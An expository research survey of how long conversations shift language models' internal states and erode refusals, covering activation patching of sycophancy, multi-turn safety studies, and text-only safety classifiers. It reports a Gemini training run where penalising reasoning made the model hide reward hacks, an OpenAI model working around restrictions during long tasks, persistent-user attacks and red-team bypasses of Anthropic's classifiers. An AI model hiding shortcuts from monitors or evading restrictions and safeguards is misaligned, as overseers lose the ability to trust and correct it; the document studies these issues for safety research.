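*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports patches in both directions between plain questions and questions with a user's opinion added. Copying the internal state from the plain question into the run with the opinion reduced sycophancy in a Llama model by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%, so the copied state affects the answer. But the patch was made at a late layer, where the state may already contain the chosen answer, so the result doesn't show how the opinion produced that answer.

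### Why a late patch always works

For the last token before the reply, both ends of the restoration curve are known in advance. In a model with rotary encoding, this token has the same vector before the first layer in both runs, so copying it there restores 0%. After the last layer, the next-token probabilities depend only on this token's vector, so copying it there restores 100%. The curve therefore runs from 0% to 100% whatever the mechanism, and only its shape between those ends is informative.

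Qasim and colleagues demonstrated the extreme case with what they call cross-task patching. They ran a small model, SmolLM2 135M, on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", then replaced the residual stream from the question about France with the one from the question about Australia. The patched model answered "Canberra" whichever of the 30 layers they patched, and its output probabilities exactly matched those of the Australia run. They found the same exact match at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B.

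They expected this result because once the vectors at every position match those of another prompt, the remaining layers compute the same thing they would for that prompt. The experiment supports their claim that the residual stream contains everything the later layers use. It can't show which part of the stream matters for an answer, because the whole stream is replaced.

A poorly chosen source for the copied state can cause a similar problem. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) tests memory for sounds over several turns by copying states from successful runs into failed ones with the same class label. A late state from a successful run may supply the answer. Copying the state to eight layers below the one where probes worked best improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. But the state came from the higher layer, so the weak effect might only mean that the lower layer couldn't use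 it.

Chen, Ying and colleagues added a control that made the shape of the curve informative. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong when the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". In the control, instead of stating an opinion, they swapped the letters of two options so that the correct answer moved from D to B. The model's output changed from D to B in both cases.

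In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the last token's state from the plain run into the control run had almost no effect before layer 17, but copying it into the opinion run began to restore the original answer at around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues traced the opinion's effect to a small set of early attention heads. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the effect was spread over more heads.

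The same heads were active when the user proposed a different answer after the model had answered correctly. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer. Two conversations can therefore lead to the same wrong answer through different parts of the network, and a patch that works after one conversation may fail after the other.

### The stored values are still there

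Patching a middle layer replaces the current state but leaves the keys and values from earlier turns in place. Later layers can still attend to them and restore the conversation's influence.

Suppose a conversation lowers the yes/no score from +3 to −2, with 2 points of the drop coming from the first ten layers and 3 from the layers above. If the effects simply add up, copying in the empty-chat state at layer 10 raises the score to 0, reversing 40% of the drop. The state at layer 10 was a cause of the changed answer, but not the only one. For the same reason, a patch in an early layer may have no effect even when the conversation had already affected the model there.

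*Written Once, Read Differently* shows when later tokens draw on an earlier answer. Armstrong tested 22 open models using 3,600 pairs of yes/no questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" in one version of the conversation and "No" in the other, so the two versions differed in exactly one token. Armstrong then copied the change in state at that token from one version into the other.

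At the start of the network, this patch reproduced the whole effect on the second answer. It reproduced less and less in deeper layers, because information from the original answer had already reached later tokens. In Qwen models, the patch kept nearly its full effect until 35% to 65% of the way through the layers and then lost it quickly. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, its effect began to fade gradually after 15% to 30% of the layers. Armstrong's curve for this patch is the opposite of the one for the last token, as expected if information moves from the earlier answer to the new question.

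Researchers can test the stored values directly by blocking attention to them. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) does this with the earlier replies of models that answer questions about videos. The replies were blocked at every turn, including from the user's later messages, so information from them couldn't reach the answer indirectly through those messages. Accuracy at intermediate turns rose from 23.7% to 34.5% in InternVL3.5 8B and from 9.2% to 17.1% in LLaVA-Video 7B, so the models' own earlier replies had been lowering their accuracy.

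Blocking too much attention restores the original answer by construction. If no token of the question could attend to any earlier turn in any layer, the model would essentially repeat its empty-chat computation, and the experiment would show only that the conversation mattered. Blocking a few layers, heads or turns at a time is more informative.

### Testing a single direction

To find out whether a particular direction matters, researchers change only the projection onto it. For a state h and a direction u of length 1, Armstrong used

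h ← h − (h · u − m) u

where m is the average projection on ordinary text. If the projection is 5 and m is 1, the formula subtracts 4u. Unlike activation capping, it changes the state whether the projection is too high or too low.

Armstrong computed a direction, u, from the average difference between the model's states after a fixed "Yes" and after a fixed "No". Setting the states' projection onto u to its average in the middle layers left between −3% and 15% of the first answer's effect in the 19 instruction-tuned models. Doing the same with a random direction left 75% to 106%. This is good evidence that the first answer influences the second through u.

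However, the random control is weaker than it seems, because removing a random direction barely changes the state. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the state's projection onto such a direction is typically only about 1/64 of the state's length. A stricter control would move the state in a random direction by the same distance as the tested intervention does. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses controls of this kind, replacing a copied state with vectors of the same length at increasing angles to it.

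An intervention can also affect more than the behaviour it targets. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models answered a question and then faced a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Where steering had any effect, it changed both how often models abandoned correct answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. Measuring only the abandoned answers could therefore make steering appear to reduce sycophancy when it had made the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

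A direction's effect may also depend on the context, as when the steering vector reversed its effect after the chakra conversation. In Armstrong's experiments, the same step along the direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 96% of questions in one version of Qwen3 4B. In that model, the attention heads that used the direction had the reverse effect under a different system prompt.

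### States the model never reaches

Patching is meant to show how a model normally works, but it may put the model in a state that never normally occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

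If a researcher copies only the factuality projection from an empty chat and leaves the rest of the state as it was after the conversation, the result can also be an unnatural vector. Copying the whole vector avoids this at that token, but the model still combines the copied vector with stored values from a conversation in which that vector never occurred.

Grant and colleagues found that several common methods for changing a model's internal state produce states unlike its natural ones. They call this difference harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and harmful if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the expected answer can then appear for the wrong reason.

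An edit can damage a model simply by being too large. When Armstrong removed the direction at every token in Gemma 2 27B, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 1,440%. With the first token left unedited, the increase was 10% in this model and at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-tuned models. Many models direct much of their attention to the first token, so disturbing it can affect everything after it.

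Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect bad interventions by measuring how far the new state lies from natural ones. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, but some interventions activated them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on them.

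On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these interventions, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the others. A better test was to limit later neurons to the range of values they have in normal runs and check whether the changed answer remained. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

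The problem seems to be rare in some models. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only when an optimiser had found the intervention after the researchers excluded the direction the model normally uses. Liu and Chen's results are a reason to trust plain copying more than directions optimised to produce a particular answer.

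### Restoring the response to one part of the context

Researchers first used vectors like these to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson copied a "task vector" from a prompt with examples into one without them, and the model then performed the task. Todd and colleagues built similar "function vectors" from the outputs of a few attention heads. Later work on in-context learning of representations found that a model's vectors for familiar words can shift to match the layout of an invented map as the context includes more routes through it.

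A study from November 2026 applies this approach to particular passages in a prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, compared pairs of prompts that differed in one passage. The passage was either a rule, such as an instruction to answer in JSON instead of a Markdown list, or evidence, such as a text that gives a value as 2024 instead of 2029. They define the residual response as

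residual response = state with the original passage − state with the altered passage

and measure it at the last token of the prompt. They then ran the altered prompt, added the response to its state, and checked whether the model chose the same next token as with the original passage. The table shows how often it did.

| Vector added | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: matching response | 94% | 100% | 100% |
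| Rule: response without the rule's content | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| Rule: mismatched response | 10% | 31% | 5% |
| Evidence: matching response | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Evidence: response without the evidence's content | 44% | 20% | 37% |
| Evidence: mismatched response | 35% | 25% | 4% |

The comparison vectors restored far fewer choices, so the result isn't due to disturbing the model's state in general. But adding the difference between two states to one of them gives exactly the other, so the experiment is equivalent to copying the whole state at the last token. Some of the recovery follows from that. The figures for evidence may be lower because later layers drew on the altered fact, which was still in the prompt.

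Another test avoids this problem. Attention adds up contributions from individual tokens, so the researchers could separate the part that came directly from the passage. Replacing only this part restored a median of 74% to 88% of a rule's effect on the model's scores, depending on the model, and 86% to 94% of the effect of evidence. Changes in how much attention went to unchanged tokens accounted for less than 2%. So the model's answer depended mainly on the values it took from the passage.

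The split could differ for a long conversation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues replaced one passage with another, but a conversation adds thousands of tokens, which necessarily take attention away from the question's tokens.

The same approach could repair some errors. Where a model had contradicted its evidence, the researchers amplified the contribution from that evidence just before the wrong fact. At four times the normal contribution, the models chose the token supported by the evidence in 32.5% of cases, compared with 5% for a random vector of equal length. The share of continuations that stated the correct fact rose from 28.8% to 57.5%, compared with 25% for the random vector. Amplifying the contribution from rules that a model had failed to follow never restored the right token, even at 16 times the normal level.

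Chen, Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by how far the right token was behind the one the model chose. If the gap is 3 and each unit of amplification closes it by 1.5, the model should switch at an amplification of 2. This estimate correctly predicted whether the choice would change in 79% of cases. The gap was typically 14.6 for the failed rules and 5.4 for the contradicted facts. A passage can therefore move the state in the right direction without changing the answer.

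The researchers also tested prompts that taught a task through labelled examples. The label tokens accounted for 91% to 99% of the examples' direct effect on the answer, even though the model had to relate the labels to the inputs to infer the task. If long conversations work the same way, a few short replies such as "Yes" and "No" could have more direct influence than the long messages around them. However, all these experiments used single prompts and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

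### A formula for context and steering

The belief interpretation of the Gemma experiments added up evidence on a log-odds scale, with steering as a shift in the starting belief. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed and tested a fuller formula of this kind. They consider whether a model will answer in line with a persona after N example exchanges that fit the persona and with a steering vector of strength m:

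log-odds of a persona-matching answer = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the model's starting inclination, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes each additional example count less than the one before.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. The table shows the probability of a persona-matching answer without steering and with steering that adds 2 to the log-odds.

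| Examples in context | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 27% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 25 | 73% | 95% |
| 64 | 98% | over 99% |

The model reaches even odds when the formula equals zero, at

N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1 / (1 − α))

Changing the answer then takes 4² = 16 examples without steering and 2² = 4 with it, so a moderate change in the state can greatly reduce the context needed.

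The formula also predicts that behaviour can flip suddenly while the underlying belief changes smoothly. Between 15 and 17 examples, the probability in this case rises only from 47% to 53%, but if the software always picks the more likely answer, the model switches from never matching the persona to always matching it. A developer who tested the model with 15 examples would see no warning of this switch in its answers, although the log-odds would show how close it was.

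Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement, and the context contained up to 128 examples. They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the personas, and the predicted turning points N* correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

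The fits are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers fitted the formula to average behaviour rather than to individual questions, and they predicted behaviour at each held-out steering strength using results from other strengths for the same persona. Many S-shaped curves with four adjustable constants might fit nearly as well. A harder test would be to predict, from a new conversation's content alone, how it will affect the model.

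The formula holds only for moderate steering. When steering was very strong, its effect was no longer proportional to its strength. Steering also usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. Since a is a constant, the formula also can't explain why steering had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation.

The fit also doesn't show that examples and steering act through the same internal state, because two separate mechanisms could both add to the log-odds of an answer. Bigelow and colleagues report that steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length computed from a single question. If more context only moved the state further along one direction, both vectors would point the same way and work equally well. A researcher could test the connection directly by holding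 the state's projection onto the steering direction at its empty-chat value while adding examples. If the examples acted through that direction, the answer would stop changing, whereas a random edit of the same size would leave their effect intact.

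## Whether preference training holds in long conversations

Before releasing a chatbot, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. In the log-odds formula that Bigelow and colleagues tested, this training would help set the model's starting inclination, b, and a conversation would then add evidence that can outweigh it. Whether that happens in practice depends on what the training rewards and how well its effects carry over to contexts outside the training.

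### The training objective

Preference training commonly looks for the model π that maximises

J(π) = average over training prompts x of [expected r(x, y) − β × KL(x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply. The KL divergence measures how far the reply probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π₀:

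KL(x) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The sum is over all possible replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Without this penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

If the model could adjust its replies to each prompt independently, the best solution would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

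where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If refusing and complying are the only two replies, this reduces to

log-odds of refusing after training = log-odds before + (reward for refusing − reward for complying) / β

Suppose refusing has a reward of 1, complying has a reward of 0, and the penalty for departing from the starting model has a weight β of 0.25. Training then adds 4 to the log-odds of refusing. If the starting model refuses a request 30% of the time, the trained model refuses it 96% of the time. But if a long conversation lowers the starting model's chance of refusing to 2%, the same addition raises it only to 53%. Long conversations could therefore weaken refusals even if the training carried over to them in full, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to a starting model that also responds to context.

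### Contexts outside the training prompts

In a chat, the prompt x includes all the earlier turns. J averages only over the training prompts, so a conversation outside that set doesn't affect it. Two models that behave identically on the training prompts get the same J, even if one of them complies with every harmful request after turn 50. The penalty also applies only to the training prompts, so it gives no protection in other conversations.

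Including a few long conversations in training may not help much. Suppose they make up 1% of the prompts, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. If the model's refusal rate in long conversations fell from 100% to 50%, the average reward would drop by 0.005. A fall from 100% to 99.5% on the short prompts would lower it by about the same amount, so training on the average reward would not strongly favor correcting the larger failure first.

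### The same reply by another route

Both terms of the objective depend on the model only through the probabilities of its replies, not directly on the internal states that lead to them. Training does change those states, because it can change the replies only by changing the weights. But if two networks give the same reply probabilities on every training prompt, the objective has the same value for both, even if their internal states differ.

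One network might refuse when it represents the user's aim as harmful, and another when the latest message resembles messages it learned to refuse. If every harmful training prompt states its aim openly, the two networks score the same in training. They would differ in a conversation where the aim becomes clear only across several messages. How a network arrives at a refusal therefore matters most in contexts that the training prompts don't cover.

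### Why training can still carry over

The model uses the same weights in every context, so a change that makes it refuse a short request also affects what it computes after a hundred turns. The training objective neither guarantees nor rules out that refusals will carry over to long conversations. That depends on the network and its training data, so researchers have to measure it.

Developers can also add conversations to the training prompts. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on dialogues of one to ten turns for models that process images as well as text. The training improved safety and helpfulness over several turns and preserved strong performance on single questions. In one example, the original model answered a single question safely but drifted into unsafe advice when the user pursued the same aim over four turns. The trained model kept refusing the harmful details.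 Training on whole dialogues also addresses a problem specific to conversations. The model's earlier replies become part of its later prompts, so a change in how it replies also changes those prompts.

Preference training may not be the main source of a model's safe behaviour. In an informal research update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The team does not extend this finding to other companies' models. Supervised fine-tuning has the same two gaps as preference training, because its loss is also an average over training prompts and depends only on the probabilities the model gives to text.

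### Stated beliefs after debate and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task that filled the context. In some tasks, two models from different companies debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the subject online, and then answered survey questions on political issues. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed. The persuasion column covers attempts that relied on relevant facts.

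| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which one model complied and the other refused, so a change of position could be a move towards caution. They note that Claude often refused to answer these questions and tended to convince its partner that they might be harmful. GPT-5's 54.7% is therefore not the rate at which its safety training failed. The rate would probably also be lower for questions with an obvious answer, because the researchers favoured moral questions on which models disagree.

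Some answers would have changed by chance, without any debate. If a model supports a statement with probability 0.8 each time, two independent answers differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. The reported percentages don't subtract these chance changes. For GPT-5's political answers, chance can't explain much of the change, because only 1.7% of them changed after online research. The 13.5% change after reading is therefore probably a real effect, though a smaller one than the debate figure suggests.

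In the persuasion tests, the models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, but their actions in tasks that implied a position kept changing as the conversation went on. After debates, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%, although Claude's stated positions changed less than half as often as GPT-5's. A test that only asks a model for its opinion could therefore underestimate how much a long conversation changes its actions.

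Geng and colleagues also ran the reading task with the sentences most closely related to each survey question blanked out. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information about the topic. But a text of 80,000 words might have 4,000 sentences, so many relevant ones could have remained.

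Changing position after a good argument isn't necessarily a fault. Training may encourage some of these shifts, since a reward model may well give higher scores to replies that take the user's points seriously. Refusing clearly harmful requests is a better test of whether training holds, because the right response shouldn't depend on what the user argues.

### Padding moves refusals both ways

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length without persuasion by adding filler to the prompts of AI agents. They used a simple subset of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. The filler ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, with one run at 800,000.

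With random tokens as filler, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. Its final rate is about 10% in the abstract, but according to the results section the rate halved, which would put it near 40%. DeepSeek V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths and then more often near its maximum context length. GPT-5 refused nearly everything throughout.

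A falling refusal rate did not necessarily make an agent more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast failed even the harmless tasks, so it could not complete harmful ones either. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% while its refusals rose. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They suggest that the models may have lost ability because they were trained mostly on short sequences, but they did not test this by changing the training. If they are right, this would be a case of the coverage problem.

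These refusal figures come from prompts with the filler after the task description. An earlier conversation comes before the user's request, and when Hadeliya and colleagues put the filler there, the two models they tested lost performance more slowly. Random tokens are also very unlike a conversation. The study shows that a long context can make a model refuse more or less often, but the size of the effect could be quite different in an ordinary chat.

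### Harm that the model has to infer

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the context stated the request openly. In three others, the model had to combine information to work out the harmful aim. They tested each condition with no background text, with 16,000 tokens from books, and with 64,000. They counted a reply as safe unless a judge model gave it the maximum score for fulfilling the harmful aim, so the safe replies include partial or failed answers as well as refusals.

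The table shows the share of safe replies for five of the models and the average for all 15. The figures for inferred harm are averages across the three conditions.

| Model | Stated, no background | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no background | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
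| Qwen3 Next 80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

For openly stated requests, the average rate of safe behaviour fell only from 100% to 95% at 64,000 tokens, and it would have been about 97% without Gemini 3 Flash. This is good evidence that safety training can work in contexts far longer than an ordinary question. It doesn't show that training on short prompts is enough, because the developers may also have trained on long ones.

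Length explains only a small part of the weakness on inferred harm. The gap between stated and inferred harm was 45 percentage points without background text and grew to 53 points at 64,000 tokens. Most of the added loss had appeared by 16,000 tokens, where the average for inferred harm was 43%. Qwen3 Next, however, became safer with more text.

The models could usually infer an aim from context. When the aim was harmless, GPT-OSS 20B inferred it in 95% to 100% of cases, including at 64,000 tokens. More written reasoning before the answer also helped. At 64,000 tokens, when it had to infer the harm from context, GPT-OSS 120B replied safely 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. The weights were the same at both settings, so training had given the model an ability to respond safely that it didn't always use.

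Further safety training gave mixed results. Fu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two versions that other researchers had trained for safety. When harmful requests were stated openly, the share of safe replies rose from 72% to 100% in both versions. When the harm had to be inferred, it rose from 34% to 82% in one version and to 55% in the other. But in a separate test, the two versions refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing more requests of any kind, rather than from recognizing harmful aims better.

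### A persistent user

The studies of padding and inferred harm used single prompts, so they didn't test back-and-forth conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who keeps pursuing a harmful aim. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B with one request for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A safety classifier labelled every reply.

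Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. Most of the decline came early. For GPT-OSS 20B and the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from 90% at the first reply to 46% at the sixth and 28% at the 51st.

As the conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the replies depend on the history and not only on the latest message. That fits the evidence for carryover, but they acknowledge that the user can still pursue the original aim with a message that looks harmless by itself. Longer conversations also gave the user more attempts. Making the original request after 50 harmless exchanges would show whether length alone has any effect.

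They link the decline to training that mostly scores isolated replies to short prompts, but they did not compare models with different training. Their sources for this description date from 2022 and 2023, so it may not fit the newest models. Their results show that safe first replies don't guarantee safe later ones, but they tested only two requests, so the exact percentages may not apply to others.

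### What OpenAI has reported

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges with ChatGPT, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may point a user to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The weights don't change during a chat, so only the training's effect on the replies degrades. The post gave no failure rate.

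According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 model was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further training to recognise risks that emerge gradually. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others.

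These improvements are hard to interpret without baselines. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The gain can't have started from 95%, because the result would exceed 100%, so the 2026 tests must have been harder than the earlier ones or have measured something else. OpenAI describes the 2026 tests as challenging cases, and they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

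The update also gave the model short notes on safety-relevant facts from the user's earlier conversations. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. These gains combine the effects of the training and the added notes, so they don't measure the effect of training alone.

Agents that work for hours or days have a related problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that sometimes worked around restrictions during long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model and found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. After OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, it "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (longer runs). The post doesn't say how much longer, and OpenAI added monitoring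 at the same time. Still, this suggests training on long tasks can extend safe behaviour, and some failures come from losing track of an instruction rather than from persona drift.

### Behaviour without internal measurements

None of these behavioural studies measured internal states. Geng and colleagues use the word "belief" for what a model states or does, and leave its internal representations to future work. A falling rate of safe replies could have several internal causes. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so while the recent conversation makes it more likely to comply. It may also have lost track of an earlier instruction.

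Salmani and Lewis used open models, so researchers could repeat their conversations and record the model's internal state at the last token before each reply. They could project that state onto a refusal direction, as Pan and colleagues did for agents, and onto a direction for whether the request is harmful. If the harmfulness projection stayed high while the refusal projection fell, the model would still represent the request as harmful, but this would no longer lead it to refuse. If both fell, the conversation would have changed how the model represents the request. The two results would call for different training. Researchers would first have to check that both directions still work late in a conversation, since probes trained on single questions can fail at that point.

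### Penalising words instead of conduct

In a small training run at Google, the reward depended on what a model wrote about its conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong.

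During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

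If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would correspond to 126 at the end. Hacks the model never mentioned in its reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would fall only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though its conduct got worse.

Suppose passing a task earns a reward of 1 and writing about a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. A model that fails honestly gets 0, one that passes by a shortcut and writes about it gets 0.5, and one that passes by a shortcut without mentioning it gets 1. The training then favours silent shortcuts, even though the developer wanted to discourage all shortcuts. A penalty for the shortcut itself would remove this incentive, but only for shortcuts the developer can detect.

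Training on long conversations could have a similar side effect. If a reward model penalizes replies that don't sound like the usual assistant, the model being trained could learn to keep the assistant's tone late in a chat while its actions continue to drift. Google's run doesn't show that this happens, since it involved written reasoning about tasks rather than conversations and didn't measure internal states. Developers could check for it by training one copy of a model on long conversations with such a reward, leaving another copy without that training, and comparing their wording, actions and internal states after the same conversations.

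## What classifiers that read the text can miss

Besides training models to avoid harmful replies, many developers use an output classifier to block them. The classifier reads only the text, so a long conversation might change the model's internal state without the classifier detecting it. Whether this matters depends on how the change affects the replies.

### When the replies don't change

Suppose a conversation shifts a model's state but leaves the probability of every possible reply the same. No classifier could detect the shift from the replies, however capable it was. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the general limit. If P₀ is the distribution of texts without some change and P₁ the distribution with it, the balanced accuracy of a monitor that reads one text is at most

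½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of changed cases that the monitor flags and the share of unchanged cases that it passes. The total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When TV is 0, balanced accuracy can't exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing.

An internal shift that leaves the probability of each reply unchanged does no harm through the replies. But the probabilities have to stay the same for every message the user might send next, and for any actions the model takes as well as its prose. A shift that has no effect on a coding answer could still change the reply to a personal disclosure two turns later.

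Actual monitors often do much worse than the limit. Xu asked nine language models to judge whether an assistant had given a user someone else's data. Some of the leaks were so obvious that a 20-line program caught them all, yet the models' balanced accuracy on these averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence about what to check raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. So if a classifier finds no difference in the text, that is weak evidence that there is none.

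Even when a shift in the model's internal state affects its replies, a text classifier could miss it for four reasons. A reply may be harmful only in the context of the conversation. Harm may build up over many replies that are each acceptable. The chance of a harmful reply may rise before one appears. Finally, the classifier is often a language model itself, so a long context may affect it too.

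### Replies that depend on the conversation

The reply "That sounds like a sensible plan" is harmless after a user describes a holiday but dangerous after a user describes stopping a vital medicine. A classifier that reads only the reply cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in Anthropic's own safeguards. The company's earlier system used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output in isolation. Further testing showed that the input classifier could miss a harmful request whose parts looked harmless separately, and that the output classifier could miss a reply whose meaning was clear only alongside the input.

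Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the conversation that led to it. The classifier checks the prompt first, then checks the reply repeatedly as the model writes it. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well when given the reply.

Anthropic compared the systems by offering testers rewards for getting past them. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious failure of the system if it worked on more than five questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

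| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such a method | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
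| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

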